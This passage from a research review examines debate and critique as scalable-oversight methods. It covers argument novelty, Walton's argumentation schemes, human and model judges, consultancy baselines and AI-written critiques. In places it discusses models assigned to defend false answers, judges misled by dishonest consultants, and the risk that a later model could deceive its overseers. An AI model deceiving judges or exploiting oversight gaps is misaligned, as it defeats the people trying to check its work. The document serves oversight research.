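One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. With the plain prompt, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. When asked for diversity, four of the five also argued that handwashing saves lives, as one human writer had. Only one made another writer's argument that religious purification is a search for the sacred. One model argued that extreme cleanliness keeps people apart, which no human writer had said. Across the *New York Times* debates, between 40 and 52 per cent of the main arguments from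 models asked for diversity had no human counterpart. Those arguments may still be good, since a handful of invited writers can't cover everything worth saying.

In debate, a second model may overlook the same objection as the first. Even critics from different companies may have similar habits, and on the Bayesian account their agreement should then count for less than the agreement of two people who worked separately. Assigning debaters opposite answers makes them defend different conclusions, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find the unusual objection that a specialist would raise.

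Training could make this worse. Kim and colleagues ran six automatic evaluators, including reward models, which learn from human preferences to score text. All six tended to prefer essays whose main argument other writers had also made over essays whose main argument was unique, doing so in roughly 59 to 75 per cent of the debates that compared the two. Common arguments may be common because they are good, but a debater trained with such an evaluator could learn to avoid rare arguments even when the judge needs one.

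### Schemes in model-written arguments

These content measures don't show how many schemes the writers used. One human writer in the *New York Times* debates cited Hurricane Sandy as a case of inadequate flood protection. If ten others had each cited a different storm, every supporting argument could count as unique, even though all would be arguments from example. A model could also defend one familiar conclusion with an expert's opinion, an analogy and a prediction of its consequences. A comparison of main arguments would then show only repetition, although the model had used three schemes.

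No published study appears to label the transcripts of oversight debates by Walton's schemes. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* uses nine argument types, but they mix forms of reasoning with subjects such as law, and the study does not report how common each type was. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of model-written argument.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used a model to label the types of argument in essays. Essays by people who relied heavily on AI appealed more to statistics and expert opinion, while essays written without AI drew more on personal experience. AI debaters may therefore use argument from expert opinion much more often than Clinton and Trump did. But the study's labels are broad, and the essays had no opposing side.

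*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* applies Walton's schemes themselves. Nine models gave their views on 200 moral dilemmas, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the most prominent scheme in each answer. It also labelled the reasoning that eight of the models produced before answering, using a summary where the company does not release the original. Value-based practical reasoning, which recommends an action because it promotes something of value, accounted for about 72 per cent of the reasoning and 67 per cent of the final justifications. Argument from consequences rose from about 8 per cent of the reasoning to 16 per cent of the justifications.

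These figures reflect the questions as much as the models. Answering a moral dilemma means deciding what someone should do and which values matter, so value-based practical reasoning fits almost any answer. A debate about a factual question, such as the age of a mill, would produce a very different mix of argumentation schemes.

The move towards consequences shows how a new scheme can appear with almost no new content. Suppose the argument in a model's reasoning is that a doctor should keep a secret because the patient's trust is valuable, and the argument in its answer to the user is that the doctor should keep it because revealing it would destroy that trust. The first is value-based practical reasoning and the second is an argument from consequences, but both rest on the same concern about trust.

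The reasoning and the justification had the same scheme in 77 to 79.5 per cent of dilemmas for five of the eight models, and in 58 to 66.5 per cent for the other three. Some of the mismatches are probably labelling errors. If Claude chose the right label nine times in ten, with independent mistakes, two arguments of the same scheme would receive matching labels only about 81 per cent of the time. Such errors could explain nearly all the mismatches in the first five models. They can't easily explain why arguments from consequences doubled, since random mistakes should affect the reasoning and the justifications about equally. The study measured how often two judges agreed about failed defences, but only Claude assigned the schemes.

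The labelling agent in *R-Debater* reads speeches of 1,000 to 1,500 Chinese characters from human debating tournaments. For each speech, it lists which of seven schemes appear and gives a short reason for each. Its labels matched those of experts fairly well, with a kappa of 0.72. A second agent rates how well the speaker used each scheme. To write its own speech, R-Debater retrieves related speeches with highly rated schemes as examples. Another agent then checks the draft's use of schemes, its relevance and whether it stays on the assigned side, and sends it back for revision if it fails.

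Removing the part of R-Debater that handles schemes lowered its average score for speech quality from 0.83 to 0.53, the largest drop from removing any of the three parts tested. Schemes therefore seem to help the system write speeches that score well. The test did not measure whether those speeches used schemes new to the debate, and a system that imitates successful speeches might well reuse the same few.

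An auditor could adapt the labelling agent for debates between models, but would have to apply it to each argument separately. For a whole speech, the agent lists which schemes appear but not how often, so a speaker who gives one example gets the same list as one who gives five.

Objections need to be recorded separately. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents' decisions, tests an argument with Walton's critical questions and calculates the share of applicable questions that have an answer. If five questions apply to an expert's testimony and the debaters answer three, coverage is 60 per cent. Tracking that share from turn to turn would show when a reply addressed a doubt that earlier speakers had left open, even if it used a familiar scheme and much of the same wording.

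## Debate experiments with human judges

A transcript is enough to measure how much new material a debate contains, but finding out whether that material mattered requires a judge's verdict. Most experiments with human judges compare debate with consultancy. The early ones used questions about stories that the judge could not read, or could read only briefly.

### Debates about a story

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two studies of debate on hard questions from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY. People argued for opposing answers, in a single turn in one study and with a second turn for rebuttal in the other. The judges could look at the story for 90 seconds. Neither study found that the arguments significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

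Michael and colleagues suggest that these judges may have learnt more from skimming the story than from the debaters' excerpts. The debaters also faced at most one rebuttal, and the judges could not question them. In their own 2023 experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges and let them question the debaters and prolong the debate. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, twelve of them from New York University's debating team. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

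| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Quoted text that was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 3% |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 2% |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 35% |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 26% |

When people argued, judges did ten percentage points better with debate than with consultancy. If the two protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 4 per cent of the time. The timing weakens the comparison, because the debates began in February and the consultancies only in June, and the group of debaters changed in between.

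Judges in the consultancies saw more of the story than judges in the debates, 5.8 per cent on average against 3.5 per cent, but still made more mistakes. Debate's advantage therefore can't come from the number of new premises. It more likely comes from who chose them. A consultant defending a wrong answer leaves out the passage that would expose it, while in a debate the opponent looks for that passage.

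With GPT-4, there was no significant difference between debate and consultancy. About a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, and judges rated it well below the human debaters for engaging with the other side's arguments. Repetition may have made these debates less useful, but GPT-4 was also worse than humans at finding evidence. It also misled judges less often. When GPT-4 defended the wrong answer in a consultancy, judges chose that answer 13 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for human consultants. An opponent therefore had less deception to expose and less to contribute.

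Khan and colleagues then found that debate between models clearly helped judges. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that a model rated most likely to persuade a judge. The researchers trained and screened 21 people, who judged questions about 47 stories. They were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy, and 60 per cent when they saw only the question and the two answers. Letting the judge ask questions during the debate did not affect accuracy. Better debaters probably explain much of the contrast with the earlier GPT-4 result, though the judges and the rules also changed.

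### A quotation is usually a new premise

In these experiments, debaters mostly supply quotations. Suppose the question is why a captain in a story turned the ship around. One debater answers that the captain was afraid, and quotes a line in which the captain's hands shake. The other answers that the captain was following orders, and quotes a message recalling the ship. Both are arguments from sign, because each treats a detail in the text as a sign of the captain's motive. A labeller would record one scheme used twice, even though the message may settle the question. If the first debater then quotes a line showing that the captain never opened the message, the judge again learns something important without seeing a new scheme.

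Khan and colleagues warn that without software to verify quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. The hidden-text results are therefore good evidence that verified new premises help judges, but weak evidence about whether new schemes do.

The judges' mistakes support the same conclusion, with one complication. Michael and colleagues examined every session with human debaters or consultants that ended in a wrong verdict. Their percentages are consistent with 24 debates and 25 consultancies, and a session could have several faults.

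| Fault | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to present important evidence | 11 | 5 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 | 5 |
| Dishonest side played on a mistaken intuition | 7 | 6 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| Honest side did not answer the other side | 5 | 0 |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 13 |

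In 11 of the failed debates, the judge needed premises that the honest debater never gave. In nine, the honest debater had made the decisive argument but the judge overlooked it, so restating it might have helped more than adding another quotation. The Bayesian calculation doesn't account for such lapses. Khan and colleagues also read the transcripts where their judges made mistakes. In debates, the most common fault was that the debater defending the right answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. In consultancies, it was that the judge failed to draw out the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

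### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Many people already had opinions about COVID-19, whereas few have one about an obscure science-fiction story before they judge a debate on it. GPT-4o argued in both the debates and the consultancies and could cite reference sources. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

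Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With consultancy it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, but that average combines two large changes in opposite directions, which appear when the published results are regrouped by whether the consultant was defending the right answer.

| What the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
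| Consultant defending the right answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultant defending the wrong answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

A lone consultant moved accuracy by more than 20 points in whichever direction it argued. Debate moved it by seven, in the right direction.

The advantage of debate over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics. A direct test of whether prior belief changed the effect was inconclusive (p = 0.13), so it is unclear whether debate suits one group better.

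Rahman and colleagues also come closest to recording schemes. They had two models look for persuasion strategies in the arguments and counted a strategy only when both detected it. Debaters presented conflicting evidence in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 43 to 56 per cent for consultants. Debaters pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies in 7 to 8 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 3 per cent for consultants. Consultants offered alternative explanations at least as often as debaters did. By these broad labels, debate gave judges more counter-evidence and somewhat more criticism, but almost no strategies that consultants never used. These strategies aren't Walton schemes, though, and a single label such as "conflicting evidence" could cover arguments from sign, example and expert opinion.

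People also form an opinion when they see a model's answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who knew the model was usually, but not always, right. In the first of its two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right for three of the four. Everyone could question the model before deciding, and half first read model-written arguments for both answers.

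Participants who read both arguments were right 73 per cent of the time, and those who did not were right 69 per cent of the time, a difference too small to establish a benefit. Always accepting the model's answer would have been right 75 per cent of the time. In an exploratory analysis, the opposing arguments helped when the model was wrong, but they also made participants defer less to the model in general. On average, the odds participants gave the model's answer roughly tripled among those who had read both sides and rose about fivefold among those who had not.

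In the other experiment, 106 freelancers researched 48 questions online, for about 20 minutes each, after reading GPT-4's answers, which were right three-quarters of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written for each answer and which worked much like critical questions. Where GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one item on the list would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But the lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with them and 74 per cent without. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. A judge who has the right question must still pick it out of the list, research it and interpret the result, which an opponent in a debate has a reason to do.

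### The 2026 experiment with 507 judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported five experiments in which 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments. Each person first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans had or had not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that in the 1970s the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, constraining an existing market, or that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, taking three turns of up to 100 words for each side.

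In the debate on that question, the side defending the true statement said that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that American regulators banned civil supersonic flights over the country in 1973. The other side answered that nobody can ban something that does not functionally exist. The debate gave the judge names and dates they may not have known or remembered. Unlike the judges of the story debates, this judge had no verified quotations and had to decide which account was more believable.

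The table compares the basic debate experiment with consultancy, using head counts worked out from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

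The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), and consultancy produced no gain. Mistaken judges switched to the right answer about as often after consultancy (16 of 39, or 41 per cent) as after debate (19 of 54, or 35 per cent). The protocols differed far more in how often judges abandoned a right answer. Of the judges who had started out right, 44 per cent did so after consultancy and 11 per cent after debate. The COVID-19 experiment shows the same pattern, with judges who held mainstream views abandoning a right answer in 22.9 per cent of consultancies and 8.6 per cent of debates.

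An opponent thus seems to help mainly by stopping a bad argument from persuading the judge. An objection can do that without introducing a new argumentation scheme, as the objection to Okafor's testimony did in the Calder debate.

The debate group began ten points lower and so had more mistakes to correct, which complicates the comparison. If it had started at 51.3 per cent and its members had changed their minds at the same rates, it would have finished at about 63 per cent, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. The nine-point gap in final accuracy could also easily be due to chance in groups this small. How people changed their minds is stronger evidence for debate than the groups' final accuracy.

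A debate might also help judges answer related questions. In another of the experiments, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the question before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the related one afterwards. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the result could also be due to guessing. If the effect is real, judges may be learning a general fact, for instance that supersonic airliners existed, and applying it to the new question.

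### Voting and deliberation

Carro and colleagues also examined whether groups judge better than individuals. They sorted existing judgments into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and took a majority vote in each. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Of the 216 people in these groups, 43 moved to the right answer and 15 moved away from it, a net gain of 13 percentage points. Majority voting on the same judgments produced a gain of 19 points.

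Discussion helped judges less. In one experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after they read a debate. They then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, after which accuracy was 62.2 per cent and average confidence had risen from 66 to 71. People who have all read the same debate may have few new premises to offer one another, though nobody labelled what they said. When individual judges instead deliberated with two models that argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

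Judges' confidence still predicted their accuracy after a debate. Across the debate and deliberation experiments, judges who were at least 75 per cent confident were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges. In the story debates of Khan and colleagues, judges that confident were right 94 per cent of the time. Confidence seems to predict accuracy better when the judge has verified evidence to base it on.

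### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight models, all weaker than the debater. These are the results when the models judged without instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
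| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The small models were especially likely to favour whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. Much of Llama's apparent loss was therefore unrelated to the quality of the arguments.

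In other runs, the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate then moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Under a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent, although that drop alone could be chance, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. Panels of models didn't reliably improve on these results, and seven judges did no better than three. In three-judge panels of Claude copies, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7 per cent of the time. Deliberation did raise accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas.

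The models probably differ from people partly because their training data already contained most of the facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. An auditor who counts new premises should also find out what the judge knew beforehand, because a premise that is new to the transcript can already be familiar to the judge. For example, a person may learn something from the sentence about Concorde that a large model already knew.

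### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

A consultant in these experiments must defend a wrong answer half the time, so debate may look good only because consultancy is such a weak baseline. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) makes this objection and credits it to a 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues. On this view, debate's advantage over consultancy mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

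The COVID-19 results show how much depends on that half. Judges were right 83.9 per cent of the time with an honest consultant and 37.4 per cent with a dishonest one. If the consultant defended the right answer in a share *q* of cases and judges reacted in the same way, their accuracy would be:

37.4 + 46.5 × *q* per cent

At *q* = 0.5 this gives roughly the 60 per cent accuracy that Rahman and colleagues observed. Accuracy reaches the 70.1 per cent found for debate when *q* is about 0.7. Judges would therefore be more accurate with a consultant than with debate if the consultant was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. Judges who knew the consultant's record would probably trust it more, which would lower this threshold.

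In open consultancy the model picks its own answer, so it is not assigned the wrong one half the time, but a judge can score well without providing any oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to school mathematics problems more than 90 per cent of the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would also score above 90 per cent. That accuracy would come from the model, and would disappear if a later model had a reason to deceive.

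They therefore propose measuring how much a protocol rewards honesty. The agent score difference compares how well a model does when it argues for the true answer and when it argues for the false one:

score difference = ln(judge's probability for the true answer when the model defends it) − ln(judge's probability for the false answer when the model defends that)

A score of zero means that a debater gains as much by lying as by telling the truth. The COVID-19 results allow a rough calculation of this score, using the share of judges who chose an answer in place of the judges' probabilities.

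| Protocol | True answer wins when defended | False answer wins when defended | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 83.9% | 62.6% | 0.29 |
| Judges' opinions before consultancy | 61.4% | 38.6% | 0.46 |
| Debate | 70.1% | 29.9% | 0.85 |

By this measure, debate rewards honesty far more than consultancy does, even though an honest consultant persuades more judges than an honest debater. Consultancy also does worse than rewarding the model for agreeing with what the judge already thought. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found the same ranking in a small experiment with GPT-4o mini as the judge on 100 school mathematics questions. The objection that consultancy is a weak baseline for accuracy is therefore right. It is a weaker objection to debate as a training method, where the reward for lying matters more than the judge's average score.

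Neither measure isolates what the debaters' replies contribute. Double consultancy, which Samuel Arnesen and colleagues introduced in 2024, is better suited to that. The judge hears a consultant for each answer, but the consultants don't respond to each other, so any further gain from debate must come from the exchange between the sides. Recchia and colleagues note that double consultancy was the strongest baseline in the 2024 study. Their own experiment with arguments for both answers is the nearest equivalent with human judges. It found no clear overall gain from hearing both sides, and it did not include a full debate for comparison. The positive results from Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues all rest on comparisons with single consultancy or with judges' earlier opinions, so they can't separate the value of rebuttal from the value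 of hearing both sides.

### None of the experiments varied the schemes

These researchers varied who argued, how many sides the judge heard, how persuasive the debaters were, whether the judge could ask questions, and what the judge believed beforehand. None of them varied the argumentation schemes or the facts while holding the other fixed. The strategy labels in the COVID-19 study describe what the models happened to write, so they can't show that any strategy changed a verdict. When debate beats consultancy, it has given the judge a second speaker, new premises, objections and possibly a new scheme all at once.

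Part of the benefit of debate may not appear in the transcript as an argument. Michael and colleagues noticed that human consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, and suggest that judges trust a consultant's claims less. In a debate, a claim gains credibility when an opponent who has read the whole story doesn't challenge it. A list of argumentation schemes would miss this effect because there is no objection to classify.

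## Do model critiques raise objections that people and templates miss?

In a debate, the judge sees objections mixed with quotations and arguments for each answer. Critique experiments isolate the objections, so researchers can compare the flaws a model lists with those people find unaided, or with the critical questions in Walton's templates.

### Early experiments with summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, researchers at OpenAI asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of one aspect of a longer text. Some also saw eight critiques from a model trained for the task, which they could adopt or edit. People with this help found about 50 per cent more flaws than those without it. Most of the extra flaws were minor omissions.

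Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had hidden on purpose. People found it 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. The writers of these misleading summaries also judged whether each critique was valid.

| Critiques of a misleading summary | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
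| Invalid critiques per summary, worked out from the rows above | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Critiques per summary that were both valid and novel | 0.18 | 0.24 |

People wrote more critiques and the share that were invalid barely changed, so the number of invalid ones rose too. The last row is the most relevant to novelty, and its increase is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the gain in valid critiques came from points that were not novel.

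In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review Python programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors added subtle bugs to the programs before the review. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The reviewers made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

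One program was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called "safedir". It only checked whether the file's path began with that name, and CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. Pointing out an exception to a rule is a familiar kind of objection, but this one depends on a technical detail that a reviewer could easily miss. CriticGPT also made other complaints in the same review and overstated their seriousness.

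Contractors preferred reviews by a person working with CriticGPT to reviews by a person alone 60 per cent of the time when the bugs were ones ChatGPT had made by itself. People working alone reported the fewest bugs that didn't exist, the models reported the most, and the teams fell in between. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also included more nonexistent ones.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In the other 76 per cent, the problem was either less serious or not there. When a second contractor rated these answers without a critique, only 6 per cent got a similarly poor rating. The 24 and 6 per cent figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT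 had flagged.

Finding more bugs did not always lead to better verdicts. In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them, and McAleese and colleagues found that it could not spot the bugs in these harder programs.

### Critiques of scientific papers

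The best recent evidence on whether models raise new objections comes from peer review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI reviewers, which could also read the papers' code and search the web. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

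| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

About 26 per cent of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews. Of those, 82 per cent were correct, and 48 per cent were correct, important and well supported. So out of every 100 AI criticisms, roughly 21 were correct points that no human reviewer had made, and 12 or 13 of those met all three standards. The 26 per cent figure is uncertain, plausibly between 16 and 35 per cent, partly because another model decided which criticisms matched human ones.

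One AI reviewer examined the code for a chemistry simulation and warned that a calculation could fail when some of its stored states became too similar. It quoted the line of code and the software's documentation and reproduced the failure in a small test. A human reviewer of the same paper asked for a comparison with a standard method. Both are ordinary objections to a scientific method, but the AI reviewer had the advantage of having checked the code.

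Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as matching if they were about the same fault in the same part of the paper, even if their evidence differed. A labeller looking for new premises would count some of those matches as new. The 26 per cent may therefore understate how often an AI reviewer's criticism gave the reader new information.

But people also raised many points that the models missed. The three AI reviewers together commented on 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46 per cent of the humans' criticisms. An extra human reviewer would probably have added many new points too, because one person's review contained only about a quarter of the criticisms in another's.

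A second AI reviewer adds less than a second human reviewer does. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different AI reviewers, about 21 per cent of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3 per cent of pairs from different human reviewers. Part of this gap may exist because each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms and probably chose the most obvious ones, while people made almost nine on average.

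Different models can still catch different mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Most of the model's critiques in the summary experiment concerned omissions, but that model could compare the summary with the original text. A critic without the original has to know what should be there. Litvak didn't measure how many errors the systems invented, so a system that complained about everything could have scored well.

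### Whether people can use a critique

Judges can also make mistakes when they evaluate a critique. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly disputed 10 per cent of the correct assessments. They changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21 per cent) as when it was right (17 per cent). If people treat critiques the same way, they will accept many invented flaws and will sometimes recognise a good objection without acting on it.

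People seem to like AI critiques. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave its 2026 submissions AI reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey with 5,834 responses, in which participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Their answers show that they found the reviews convincing, but not that the criticisms were correct.

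A shared critique may also make judges' ratings more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a tiny trial in which four people who read the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial covered only one paper and the two groups were different people, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that a critique can draw attention away from flaws it doesn't mention.

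Recchia and colleagues found that lists of points to check did not improve accuracy. They also re-examined data from earlier work in which simple forms of help had looked promising, and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Recent model critiques contain correct points that people miss, but it is still unclear whether those points lead people to better verdicts.

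### Template questions and model questions

The critique studies compare models with people and don't sort objections by scheme. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Critical Questions Generation*. They took 21 passages, already labelled with argumentation schemes, from the 2016 Clinton–Trump debates and the BBC discussion programme *Moral Maze*. They then filled in the critical questions from Walton's templates for each argument, which produced 129 questions. For example, the template for cause to effect includes a question about how strong the generalisation is that one event leads to the other. For the argument that immigration causes Americans to lose their jobs, this becomes a question about how strong the link is between immigration and job losses.

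They then asked two small models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, which critical questions each passage raised. The models wrote 495 questions, of which 308 were relevant. The others were too general, introduced new topics, challenged claims the speaker had not made, or were not usable questions. The researchers linked the relevant questions to particular arguments where they could, and checked whether each one addressed the same weakness as a template question. If it didn't, they judged whether an answer could make the argument less acceptable.

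Of the original 495 questions, 137 different ones (28 per cent) passed. Some challenged more than one argument, which gave 207 valid pairings of a question with an argument. Only 52 of these pairings (25 per cent) matched a template question. The models also missed at least 77 of the 129 template questions.

| What the question asks about | Template questions | Valid model questions, counted by pairing |
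|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 31 | 55 |
| Link between premises and conclusion | 35 | 43 |
| Consequences | 14 | 35 |
| Definitions | 0 | 34 |
| Exceptions | 23 | 7 |
| Reliability of a source | 14 | 6 |
| Alternatives | 6 | 7 |
| Other | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 129 | 207 |

The low overlap overstates how original the models were. Of the 155 pairings that matched no template question, about 100 concerned evidence, consequences or another weakness that the templates also cover. These questions usually raised the same kind of doubt about a different part of the argument. Questions about definitions are the most likely to be a new kind of objection. The templates covered exceptions and sources much better than the models did.

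This study can't show which set was more useful, because Calvo Figueras and Agerri treated the template questions as valid and tested only the models' questions. Of the model questions that matched no template, 64 per cent passed. Both models are very weak by current standards.

### The 2025 benchmark and competition

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) expanded the collection to 220 passages and nearly 5,000 questions, generated by both templates and a model. Journalists and fact-checkers judged 61 per cent of the questions useful, meaning that an answer could challenge an argument in the passage. Two annotators agreed moderately well on these labels (kappa = 0.54).

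Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 57 per cent of its questions counted as useful on average, followed by o4-mini and GPT-4o at 54 per cent. These scores are probably a little low, because a question counted as useful only if it matched one already in the collection.

The models also repeated their own templates. Half the questions from the Qwen models followed one of two patterns, such as asking what evidence the speaker provides for a claim. Claude often asked about evidence too, but was better at choosing which claim to question. It had the best score even though its questions were among the least varied, so an objection doesn't have to be unusual to be useful.

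*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a thirteen-team competition based on the same 34 passages. The winning system produced 69 useful questions out of 102 (67.6 per cent), compared with 54 (52.9 per cent) for the better of the organisers' two baselines. Three of the top four teams used argumentation schemes, but other teams found that schemes gave no benefit or made their questions rigid.

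The winner's score also gives some evidence of novelty. Software matched 51 of its 69 useful questions to ones already collected. It found no match for the other 18, which people then judged useful. Some of these may be rewordings that the software didn't recognise, but others probably raised points that neither the templates nor the earlier model had covered.

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system. GPT-4o wrote four questions with scheme templates and four without, then chose the best three. The team had already tested whether templates helped, using two smaller models, one to write the questions and one to choose among them.

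| How the model wrote its questions | Useful questions after selection |
|---|---|
| Without schemes | 57.7% |
| With all the passage's schemes in one prompt | 56.5% |
| With a separate prompt for each scheme | 51.6% |
| With and without schemes, pooled | 62.4% |

Templates alone didn't help, but combining the questions written with and without them did slightly better than either set. The best result was about 11 more useful questions out of 237 than the model achieved without templates, which could be chance. The combined set also gave the selecting model more questions to choose from, though a separate test found no benefit from writing more questions per prompt. The model took 81 per cent of its choices from the questions written with templates.

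Choosing useful questions was harder than writing them. With eight candidate questions per passage, random selection gave 56 per cent useful questions, and the selecting model reached only 59 per cent. Selection using the labels would have reached 94 per cent, so the candidates usually included enough useful questions.

### A question about the Calder mill

In the Calder debate, the early side argues from expert opinion that Lund, an architectural historian, dates the mill to the 1780s. The list that Calvo Figueras and Agerri adapted from Walton has eight template questions for this scheme. Four cover familiar ground: her expertise, her field, what she actually said and whether other experts agree. Filled in for Lund, the remaining four are:

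- Does the debater quote her directly, or give a source that someone can check?
- If not, might the debater have left out an important qualification?
- Is her statement clear, or does it use technical terms without explaining them?
- Does her date fit the known evidence?

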